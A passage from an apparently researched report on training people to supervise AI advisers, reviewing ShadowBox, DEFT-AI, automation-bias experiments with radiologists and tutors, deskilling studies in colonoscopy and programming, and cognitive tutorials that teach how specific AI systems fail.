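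The comparison groups studied the same content, so the arrangement of the material probably made the difference. This is a stronger test than comparing a new course with no course. But the theory's inventors ran the experiments, and no learner had to decide whether to accept advice from a machine.

A trainer could apply the idea to AI advice by labelling real recommendations with themes such as "the AI lacked an important fact", "the patient has a rare disease" or "the user's question suggested the answer". The case of the man with the torn aorta, whose AI adviser diagnosed a heart attack, would then appear under more than one theme. Each theme would also need cases in which the AI was right, as would any bank of AI errors.

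### Comparing decisions with an expert panel

KANE gives learners commentary on how an expert reads each scene. Trainees using ShadowBox, the method from Klein's group, see the experts' view only after committing to their own. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised ShadowBox to prepare firefighters for unusual emergencies such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks.

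Klein and Borders (2016) describe the procedure in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options and write down their reasons. The options may be actions, goals, things to watch or information to look for. Trainees then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. If the experts disagreed, the trainees also see the minority view. Finally, they write down what the experts noticed that they themselves had missed.

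The experts don't have to be present, which is useful because few organisations have enough of them to coach everyone. The method also applies cognitive transformation theory, since trainees discover the flaws in their own thinking by comparing it with someone else's.

Hintze ran the first test in 2008 with newly promoted fire officers. Klein, Hintze and a colleague then adapted the method for a US defence research programme that aimed to teach troops to deal with civilians without making enemies of them. In one of their scenarios, Marines have accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children. *How can we help novice child protection social workers to see situations* (Whittaker, Moser and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in London with feedback on video. The table gives the results of all four evaluations.

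| Trainees | Comparison | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 fire officers, one day | 15 of them did the same scenarios without seeing the experts' answers | Score on the last scenario: 86.9 with feedback, 73.6 without |
| 60 US Marines, about three hours | 31 of them did the same scenarios without feedback | Top choices matched on the last scenario: 59% with feedback, 44% without |
| 30 US Army lieutenants, 47 minutes on average, on a tablet | Their own first scenario | From 48% to 58% |
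| 83 trainee social workers | A control group did the scenarios without feedback | From 31% to 75% with feedback, from 32% to 63% without |

The Marines who got feedback had matched the panel on 46% of decisions in their first scenario. Each scenario had only three or four decision points, so the rise to 59% is about half a decision per scenario. Twenty of these 29 Marines moved closer to the panel, and eight moved further away. Among the Marines who got no feedback, 14 moved closer and 17 moved further away.

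Klein and Borders describe the assignment of Marines as random, but everyone who got feedback was at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, while 15 of the other 31 were at Camp Pendleton in California. They found no significant difference between the two camps, but the experiment is still weaker than one that divided the Marines at each camp into groups with and without feedback. The lieutenants had no comparison group, and they all did the scenarios in the same order, so an easier last scenario could have produced some of their improvement.

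Among the social workers, most of the gain came without expert feedback. The control group improved by 31 percentage points and the feedback group by 44, so the experts' videos account for about 13 points. Whittaker and colleagues report no significance tests. They write that the beginners made shallow assumptions, concentrated on the parents instead of the child, and drew conclusions from too little information.

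*Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser version of this method, used with doctors in Scotland's internal medicine training programme. Small groups watch clips of an experienced doctor managing a case such as septic shock, and stop between clips to discuss what they would do. Most trainees liked the sessions, though a minority doubted that the video added anything to an ordinary seminar. The teachers noticed that trainees could openly disagree with the expert on screen, whereas criticising a colleague's performance in a live simulation was often awkward. Disagreeing with a recorded expert could be good practice for people who must question a confident AI adviser, but the evaluation relied on feedback and didn't test whether trainees' decisions improved.

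### Does agreeing with experts show adaptive skill?

In the theory, adaptive skill is a timely change of approach that succeeds. A ShadowBox score measures neither the timing nor the success. The scenario follows its script whatever the trainee chooses, and the trainee picks from a list of options without having to think of them. A doctor who picks "measure the blood pressure in both arms" from a list of four might not think of it in a busy emergency department.

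The choice of experts is another problem. Klein and Borders started the Marine study with eight experts but dropped five because their answers didn't fit the trust-building approach to civilians that the course was meant to teach. The five had long combat experience but little experience of working cooperatively with civilians, so dropping them may have been sensible. But the score therefore measures how far trainees adopted an approach the researchers had already chosen. A Marine who learned to pick the friendliest option might have scored well. To rule this out, the course would need some encounters in which building trust was the wrong priority.

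In *Cognitive skills training* (2018), the developers, Klein, Borders and colleagues, say they had expected trainees to match the experts more closely with every scenario, but came to think that a discovery made in one scenario might not help in the next. When they wrote scenarios around a particular change of attitude, the "right" answers became obvious and trainees learned to game the exercise. They also warn that the experts' rankings are not ground truth. They would like to measure performance at work instead, but their clients often can't say which employees do the job well.

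The evaluation that came closest to testing adaptive skill used a realistic simulator of an ethylene plant. Borders and Klein found that operators trained with ShadowBox finished the scenarios faster and were 26% better at identifying the root cause of a problem, according to Chemical Processing's *Military Training Technique Improves Operator Performance*. A plant fault has a cause regardless of what experts think, so the root-cause result doesn't depend on who was on the expert panel. But this is a brief account in a trade magazine, so it deserves less weight than a full research report.

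None of these evaluations involved AI advice, although ShadowBox, the company, lists a separate tool for AI, the Cognitive Tutorial, among its *Services*. The ShadowBox format would be easy to adapt. The scenario could include an AI's recommendation, and trainees could rank what to check before accepting it. The panel would then explain what it would check and why. Where the correct answer is known, the trainer could test trainees on new cases and calculate their sensitivity, so the final score would not depend on the panel's opinion.

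### Adaptive practice, centaurs and cyborgs

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) wrote *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* for senior doctors whose trainees use AI to reason about patients. They worry about deskilling (losing a skill through disuse), never-skilling (failing to acquire it) and mis-skilling (learning the AI's mistakes as correct practice). They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers about clinical cases.

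The goal is adaptive practice, the ability to move between efficient routine and flexible problem solving. This is close to Hatano and Inagaki's adaptive expertise, but it gives routine as much weight as flexibility. A doctor who treats every repeat prescription as a new problem is as bad at adaptive practice as one who always follows routine.

A doctor has to notice when to switch from routine to problem solving. That is difficult when an AI adviser is wrong from the start, because nothing in the situation changes to prompt the switch. Abdulnour and colleagues propose treating every "AI interaction" as a signal to pause and check. According to HealthManagement.org's summary of their paper, *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, they define an AI interaction as a moment when a program gives a judgement that the user can't trace, so that trusting it takes a leap of faith.

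If doctors paused equally long over every AI answer, the AI would save them little time. Abdulnour and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of working. A "centaur" gives some tasks to the AI but keeps the critical decisions. A "cyborg" uses the AI throughout a task, going back and forth with it to refine its output. They recommend the centaur's approach for risky or uncertain tasks and the cyborg's for well-defined tasks with little risk. In *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of teaching slides for doctors, Hill adds that working as a centaur protects the struggle through which trainees develop judgement, while working as a cyborg is faster but carries a higher risk of deskilling.

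The weakness of this advice is that doctors must judge a case's risk before they choose how to work on it. They may use the cyborg approach for a dangerous case that looks routine, where a second look would help most.

### A conversation about one AI answer

DEFT-AI is the paper's guide to discussing a trainee's use of AI. It extends an older teaching framework called DEFT, which stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching. The conversation relies more on questions than on explanations, and it ends with a recommendation on how to use AI in future. In this report's terms, the trainee supervises the AI adviser, and the senior doctor teaches the trainee to do so.

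In the following invented conversation, a trainee has seen a 78-year-old woman who has been confused for two days. A urine test found bacteria, and a language model has advised treating her for a urinary infection. The trainee wants to prescribe antibiotics.

The senior doctor asks, "What did you think was wrong before you asked the AI?" The trainee had no firm idea, but infection seemed likely. The doctor then asks, "What exactly did you type?" The trainee had entered the woman's age, her confusion and the urine result, and had asked whether this was a urinary infection. Finally, the doctor asks whether the AI changed the trainee's mind or confirmed it. The trainee says the AI confirmed it, and supposes that the question had already given it the answer.

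"What evidence is there against an infection?" the doctor asks. The woman has no fever and no pain when she passes urine. The trainee also knows that many women of her age have bacteria in their urine without being ill. The doctor then asks how the trainee checked the AI's answer. The trainee hadn't checked it, so they open the hospital's guideline, which recommends looking for other causes of confusion in a patient like this before giving antibiotics. The doctor asks what has changed in the woman's life lately. Her notes show that she began taking a diuretic for high blood pressure two weeks ago. Her blood results have just come back, and her sodium is 119, when it should be at least 135. Sodium that low can cause confusion, and the new drug is a common cause of low sodium.

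The doctor asks for the trainee's own assessment before giving any feedback. "I stopped looking once the answer fitted," the trainee says. The doctor agrees, and points out that the trainee examined the woman well and found the facts that counted against an infection, but didn't include those facts or her list of medicines in the question.

The teaching covers both medicine and AI. The doctor explains how the drug lowers sodium and why they must now raise it slowly. Then they ask the AI a new question, this time without suggesting a diagnosis. They give it the full history and the medicines, and ask for possible causes and the test that would tell them apart. The AI now lists the low sodium first.

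Finally, the doctor recommends that with the next confused patient, the trainee write down three possible causes before opening the program, then ask it what's missing and check anything that would change the treatment. This is how a centaur works. For the discharge letter, the trainee may work as a cyborg and let the AI help with the wording, as long as they read every line.

In this case, the AI's first answer was reasonable given how little the trainee had told it. The senior doctor's questions exposed a fault in how the trainee had used the AI, partly because the doctor knew enough to ask about new medicines. A teacher who knew less might have followed the same steps and approved the antibiotics.

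The senior doctor should also ask these questions when the AI has been right. If trainees face them only after the AI makes a mistake, they will take the questions as a sign that it was wrong.

### Adopted before anyone tested it

Medical schools and professional bodies have taken up DEFT-AI quickly. The University of British Columbia's guidance for medical students (UBC, 2026) includes a "DEFT-AI check" during clinical reasoning. It recommends centaur mode for high-risk tasks, allows cyborg mode only for tasks such as drafting emails and study plans, and forbids students from having AI produce diagnoses or treatment plans on its own. *Teaching Fellows About AI* (AAAAI, 2026), a handout from the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology, refers doctors who train allergy specialists to the DEFT-AI paper. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Boscardin is a professor,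 offers a lesson on the method called *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*.

There seems to be no published trial of whether DEFT-AI works, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign trainee doctors to supervision with or without DEFT-AI, then test both groups some months later on a mixture of right and wrong AI answers. The trainees should take the test without a senior doctor present, because the method succeeds only if they learn to ask themselves the questions.

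### The Army's reviews of training methods

Experiments on other kinds of training can test some of the principles behind these methods. In a four-year project for the US Army, Plott, McDermott and colleagues (2014, *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance*) carried out six meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, and five experiments to fill gaps in the evidence. Each meta-analysis covered one method of teaching complex mental skills. The right-hand column below compares these methods with the six training principles from the 2018 review, a comparison that Plott and colleagues did not make.

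| Method | What trainees do | Relation to the six principles |
|---|---|---|
| Training wheels | Start with a version of the task that prevents many errors | In tension with preserving complexity |
| Scaffolding | Work with support that the trainer gradually removes | Close to case-proficiency scaling |
| Part-task training | Practise pieces of the task separately before the whole | In tension with preserving complexity |
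| Increasing difficulty | Start with easy versions, then move to harder ones | Close to case-proficiency scaling |
| Exploratory learning | Explore the task on their own, with more or less guidance | No close match |
| Learner control | Make some of the decisions about their own training | No close match |

The Army's evidence is therefore relevant to only two of the six principles. It doesn't cover the other four: feedback on flexibility, teaching a concept through varied cases, fitting rare cases into a short time, and active reflection. The best support for varied cases, among the methods described here, comes from Spiro's transfer experiments. Klein and Borders present ShadowBox as a way to give people tough cases in a short time, and it also makes trainees reflect, but they evaluated the method only as a whole, so their results can't show which part of it helped.

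Plott and colleagues built a software tool for course designers that estimates how well each training method works for a given skill and type of trainee. The estimates also depend on whether the designer cares about performance during training or about transfer. They distinguish near transfer, to tasks much like the training, from far transfer, to tasks so different that people have to adapt what they learned. For a supervisor of AI, near transfer might mean new patients with the same adviser, and far transfer might mean a different adviser that makes different mistakes.

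Far transfer is the better test of adaptive skill, and a good score at the end of a course doesn't guarantee far transfer. Spiro and colleagues found that strategies helpful early in learning often do harm later. The fire officers, Marines and lieutenants all took their final test on the day of their training, using the same kind of scenario they had practised.

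## Radiologists, tutors and endoscopists: whether domain skill catches AI errors and lasts

An organisation that needs people to supervise an AI adviser could skip special training and pick people who know the subject well. The theory of adaptive skill gives this plan some support, since the doctor who doubted the AI's heart attack diagnosis had to know what else produces the same signs. If subject knowledge protects people in this way, experts should follow wrong advice less often than novices. They should also reject no more of the right advice than novices do, because rejecting more of both would only show that they are more cautious.

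The plan also assumes that the experts will keep their skills. Once an AI does much of the work, its supervisors get less of the practice that made them good at judging it.

### Tutors who doubted good and bad advice alike

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Both groups read short messages from tutors praising students for solving a maths problem, and judged whether the praise was effective. Effective praise names something specific the student did and credits effort rather than talent, so "good job" doesn't qualify. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers.

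Each participant did five rounds of 20 messages. One round had no AI. In the other four, GPT-4 labelled every message as effective or not. The label came alone, with written reasoning, with the key words highlighted, or with both. The researchers chose the messages so that four of the 20 labels in each round were wrong.

When they saw only the label, tutors followed wrong labels 66% of the time and lay people 75.5% of the time. The gap was larger with highlighting. With the label and written reasoning, it shrank to about five percentage points and was not statistically significant. The tutors also rejected more of the correct labels, so these figures alone don't show that they were better supervisors. The last column gives d′, the measure of sensitivity, calculated from the group averages.

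| What participants saw | Wrong labels overridden (tutors / lay) | Right labels overridden (tutors / lay) | d′ (tutors / lay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 34.0% / 24.5% | 20.6% / 13.4% | 0.41 / 0.42 |
| Label and reasoning | 25.0% / 20.3% | 15.6% / 11.5% | 0.34 / 0.37 |
| Label and highlighting | 34.6% / 20.8% | 20.2% / 9.9% | 0.44 / 0.47 |
| Label, reasoning and highlighting | 28.2% / 16.1% | 16.0% / 8.3% | 0.42 / 0.39 |

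The two groups were equally bad at telling right labels from wrong ones, whatever the display. The tutors were more cautious, which lowered their accuracy because the AI was right 80% of the time. Over the whole experiment, the tutors judged 71.2% of the messages correctly and the lay people 74.7%, and both groups would have scored higher by accepting every label.

The mislabelled messages were hard for both groups. In the round without AI, tutors got 51.6% of them wrong and lay people 53.6%. A wrong label therefore added about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 22 to the lay people's.

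That round also casts doubt on the whole comparison, because without AI the tutors scored 69.6% across all the messages and the lay people 71.4%. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and every participant had just completed a short lesson on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The tutors were not experts at this task by Ericsson's rule that an expert must perform reliably better than others. The experiment is good evidence that belonging to a profession can make people more sceptical of an AI, but we can learn little from it about people who are better at the job.

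Tutors and lay people separated the AI's good labels from its bad ones better before they had seen the labels than afterwards. If an unaided answer counts as an override whenever it differs from the AI's unseen label, d′ is about 0.63 for tutors and 0.67 for lay people, higher than in any round with AI. These figures come from group averages in one modest experiment, but they fit the idea that supervisors should form their own view before seeing the AI's.

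### Radiologists and wrong ratings

Radiology is a better test because radiologists gain skill from experience that a short lesson can't supply. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

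| Experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The prediction fits these results better. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists reached the correct grade more than twice as often as the least experienced. They were also less likely to override a correct suggestion and give the wrong grade, doing so in 17.7% of cases, against 20.3% for the least experienced. Even so, they gave the wrong grade in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

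These figures date from 2023, and the AI adviser was invented. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than clinical systems make, and that no patient depended on the answers. A hospital therefore can't use the percentages to predict how often its own radiologists will be misled. They could be too high or too low, since people who rarely meet an error may check less. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, so the percentages don't show how many of the misadvised cases the radiologists would have got wrong alone.

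A newer experiment fills that gap by testing a commercial product. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. The software marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. It had marked something harmless in half of the scans.

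Three radiologists at each level of experience judged those harmless spots, giving 30 judgements per level. Without AI, the inexperienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 judgements. With the AI's mark, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. The moderately experienced radiologists went from 18 certain judgements to 14, a change that could be chance. The very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 judgements both with and without AI.

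The inexperienced readers also had the most to gain from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. So a department that kept the AI away from its junior doctors would protect them from false alarms but lose much of the benefit. However, there were only three readers at each level, so one person's habits could account for much of any difference.

### When experience doesn't help

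Both radiology experiments mainly tested commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Readers may be less alert to omission errors, in which they miss something the software failed to flag. Many readers in Kim and colleagues' experiment assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss nothing, and worried little about aneurysms it might overlook.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that tested this kind of trust on ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. They read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But when the AI marked nothing, even these professional readers overlooked cancers they could otherwise find.

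Aviation research has similar findings, though it concerns older automation rather than AI advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. In an earlier simulator study, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a simulated engine fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut down the healthy engine, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% did.

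One possible explanation for the 1998 result is that pilots learn over a long career how an aircraft behaves, but also learn to trust the automation after thousands of uneventful hours. The radiologists in the two experiments had no such history with the adviser and had seen only a handful of correct examples from it. After five years with the same product, their experience as radiologists might protect them less from its errors.

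People sometimes recognise an AI's error and follow its advice anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, gave radiology residents wrong risk estimates from an AI and recorded their image grades and patient plans. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, the residents still changed the plan to match the AI's wrong estimate. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, in which people follow a system despite knowing of evidence against it. In the weak form, people never look at the evidence.

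More subject knowledge would not have helped those residents, because they already had the right grade. It also would not help the two radiologists who told Kim and colleagues that legal risk would make them feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they doubted. An experienced supervisor in that position needs permission to disagree with the AI more than they need further training.

Part of the problem may be how people respond to advice in general, not just advice from AI. Sánchez reports an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, described as coming from either a human expert or an AI. It reduced their accuracy about as much in both cases.

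### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795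 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study is observational. It compares two periods at the same centres, with no control group of clinics that never got the AI, so other changes between autumn and winter could have contributed to the drop in detection. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma, but they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

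Other results are less alarming. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The missing findings may have been mostly minor, but these numbers are too small to prove that the doctors missed nothing important. The fall also varied greatly between centres, according to The Hospitalist's report on the study.

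"Deskilling" may be the wrong word even if the AI did cause the drop. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They knew each day whether the AI was running, and they may have searched less carefully without it. A lapse of attention would harm patients just as much as a lost skill, but it would need a different remedy.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory result.

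| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among the inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. Once the researchers allowed for which doctor had done each colonoscopy, the inexperienced group's results after the AI was removed were almost the same as before they had used it, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI.

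The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both express the change as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change and lower values mean fewer findings. The Polish estimate is 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), and the estimate for the experienced Norwegian doctors is 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss, with an odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89, would fit both studies, though the two measures aren't identical. The Norwegian result counts against a loss as large as the Polish estimate.

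The trial is less reassuring about beginners. About 17 months passed between their first phase and their last, and we might expect doctors early in their careers to improve in that time. No group trained without AI, so we can't tell whether they would have improved without it. Three of the seven also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the final phase.

### Programmers learning a new library

Beginners have no skill to lose yet, so their risk is never-skilling, or failing to develop the skill at all, rather than deskilling. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) applies this distinction to each person in a given subject, rather than sorting people into experts and novices. For example, a programmer with ten years of experience is a beginner when she starts using an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code).

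Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this situation in an experiment run through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly, more than half of whom had coded for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. A random half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

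According to Anthropic's summary, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished the second task and four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

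From screen recordings, they sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
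| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The table is not good evidence for how to use AI and still learn, because people chose their own pattern of use, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable programmers from the start. Two people are also too few to support a recommendation. A trial would have to assign the patterns at random to test whether they affect learning.

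The main comparison is properly randomised, and its result is about learning something new. Tom Smykowski, a commentator quoted by InfoQ (2026), rightly objects that it doesn't show how AI affects programmers in general, so the experiment is evidence of never-skilling rather than deskilling. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so we don't know how much either group remembered a month later. Nobody had to accept or reject an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin chose questions on debugging, reading code and concepts because they believe that supervisors of AI need those abilities. That is plausible, but the tutoring experiment is a reason not to assume that knowledge turns into good judgement about advice.

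The chat assistant is also old by late-2026 standards. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents that write code on their own, since some of their participants seemed to learn while working out what to ask the assistant.

### Practice without AI

The most commonly proposed remedy is to switch the AI off now and then. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that supervisors need practice to keep the competence their job requires, and that the AI has taken that practice away. It compares them to pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot, and argues that employers should have a duty to provide such practice instead of leaving it to individuals. It gives no figures on how well flying by hand preserves a pilot's skill.

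El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, propose that hospitals schedule sessions for trainees without any digital aids, and accept that these will bring some inefficiency and risk. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, proposes periodic tests of how well doctors reason without AI. He hypothesizes that doctors who do more of the thinking while using AI will score higher on those tests, and leaves this for others to check. He also wants to keep records of doctors' everyday reasoning with AI from their managers, because doctors who fear a bad mark may hide their doubts.

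Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic got that benefit, every 100 colonoscopies done without AI for practice would leave about eight more patients with an undetected adenoma. The number would again be close to eight for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, but zero for the experienced ones, because the AI didn't help them. The doctors who most need to practise alone are therefore the ones whose patients would be put at risk, which is a good reason to have them practise on recorded cases where the answer is known.

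Employers would also have to enforce it. In the first pilot study for the programming experiment, 35% of the people Shen and Tamkin told to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did.

No trial has tested these proposals, but the Polish clinics unintentionally ran something like one. They were in a study that switched the AI on or off according to the date. In the months after the clinics introduced AI, their doctors did 734 colonoscopies with it and 648 without, so nearly half of their colonoscopies were unaided practice. If the AI caused the fall in their detection rate, it did so despite far more unaided practice than any employer is likely to schedule.

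That doesn't rule the remedy out, but it suggests that switching the AI off may not be enough and that what people do in the practice session matters. An ordinary day without AI gives a doctor no feedback about the adenomas she missed, whereas a practice session on recorded cases could. A proper trial would also have to measure both how well people work alone and how sensitive they are to wrong advice when the AI is back on. Berger and colleagues' findings suggest that practice could preserve unaided performance without improving sensitivity to wrong advice.

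### The calculator argument

Some doctors think the worry is misplaced. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) argue in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* that deskilling becomes a serious concern only when AI carries out an entire medical task alone. They say that having to review every AI suggestion exercises doctors' judgement. When machines later take over whole tasks, they argue, doctors will use their skills for higher-level work, as mathematicians did when calculators freed them for harder problems. Doctors would spend their time checking AI systems, performing complex procedures and talking to patients.

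Oettl and colleagues' best evidence is a study in which radiology residents scored lung disease on chest X-rays with an AI tool. The residents made fewer errors, agreed with each other 22% more, and stayed alert to the tool's mistakes. This shows that the tool helped while they were using it. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists also did better with their AI, but the improvement didn't last after they stopped using it. Oettl and colleagues themselves regard never-skilling as a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling.

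One weakness in the comparison with calculators is that people can rely on a calculator without checking its answers. Losing the old skill would do little harm if an AI became that dependable. But when an AI still makes errors that only a skilled person would notice, its supervisor needs much of the knowledge that people used to gain by doing the work themselves.

Shen and Tamkin accept part of the argument. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes, and they expect skill with syntax to matter less. They expect debugging to matter more, and that is the skill in which the programmers who had used AI were furthest behind.

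## Cognitive tutorials: teaching users how a particular AI fails

People can know a subject well without knowing where a particular AI goes wrong. In the used-car experiment, for example, the AI's verdicts on photographs leaned towards "reasonable", but nobody told the buyers. To fill this gap, Shane Mueller, Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and colleagues developed the cognitive tutorial, a short course on what one AI system can do, where it fails and how its users get confused.

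### Four kinds of knowledge about a system

The content of a tutorial follows the Mental Model Matrix. Klein and two colleagues developed it after a field study of eight operators who run petrochemical plants from a control panel, according to ShadowBox's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*. They had started from the usual definition of a mental model, a person's understanding of how something works. The study convinced them that a mental model also covers how the system fails, how to work around its faults, and what confuses people about it.

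ShadowBox's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Quotient* arranges these in a four-cell table and lists machine translation as one use for cognitive tutorials. The entries below are invented examples for a nurse who translates instructions for patients.

| | Capabilities | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| The system | How it works: it chooses wording that fits patterns in the texts it learned from | How it fails: it may translate an idiom word for word |
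| The user | How to make it work: write short sentences, then translate the result back as a check | How the user gets confused: the nurse takes fluent wording as a sign that the meaning is right |

An instruction manual mostly covers the left-hand column, while a supervisor also needs the right-hand one.

ShadowBox also wants its tools to increase AI adoption, which is a different aim from improving supervision. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports experiments in which people with more detailed mental models of an AI relied on it more in general. A tutorial could therefore make people less cautious about an AI without making them better at telling its good advice from its bad advice.

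### What a rule card contains

The most detailed test of the approach is a doctoral dissertation from Mueller's own laboratory. Linja (2023), in *Explicit Rule Learning*, put each fact about an AI on a one-page "rule card". Two of her rules look like this:

| Part of the card | Classifier of handwritten digits | Tesla's driving software |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rule | If someone draws a 0 without closing the circle, the classifier often reads it as a 6 | If a residential road has no painted lanes, the car often drives in the middle |
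| Rationale | An open circle looks more like the 6s that the classifier learned from | The software may mistake the edges of the road for the edges of its lane |
| Probability | It read 78 of 100 open zeros as 6, and 60 of 100 closed zeros as 0 | A yellow traffic light, meaning "medium" |
| Examples and limits | Zeros that follow the rule and zeros that don't | Pictures or videos of both kinds |

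She found the digit rules by looking through the classifier's mistakes for patterns. For each pattern, she checked 100 digits that had it and 100 that didn't, and kept the patterns that best predicted a mistake.

After reading a card, learners practise on new cases. They predict what the AI will do, and the program tells them whether they were right, which rule applied and why. They then take a test without feedback, in which they must give the answer they expect from the AI, even when they can see it is wrong. For example, the correct response to a 0 with a gap in it is usually "6".

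### Four experiments on handwritten digits

Linja's first four experiments used a simple classifier that read 89.2% of digits correctly. She selected digits that the classifier got right about half the time, so guessing would score about 50%. The participants were undergraduates who had never used the system.

In this within-subject design, every student went through all the training conditions, with a different pair of digits for each. One student might get a rule card for 4s that the classifier confuses with 9s, and no training for 0s that it confuses with 6s. Other students got the reverse, so no condition had only the easy digits. The table shows how many of the classifier's answers the students predicted correctly.

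| Training | Study 1 (58 students) | Study 2 (51) | Study 3 (45) | Study 4 (46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | 73% | 74% |
| Examples of correct readings | 51% | – | – | – |
| Examples of errors | 56% | – | – | – |
| Examples of both | 55–56% | 69% | 81% | – |
| Rule card only | – | – | – | 85% |
| Practice with feedback only | – | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Rule card and practice | – | 73% | 92% | 91% |

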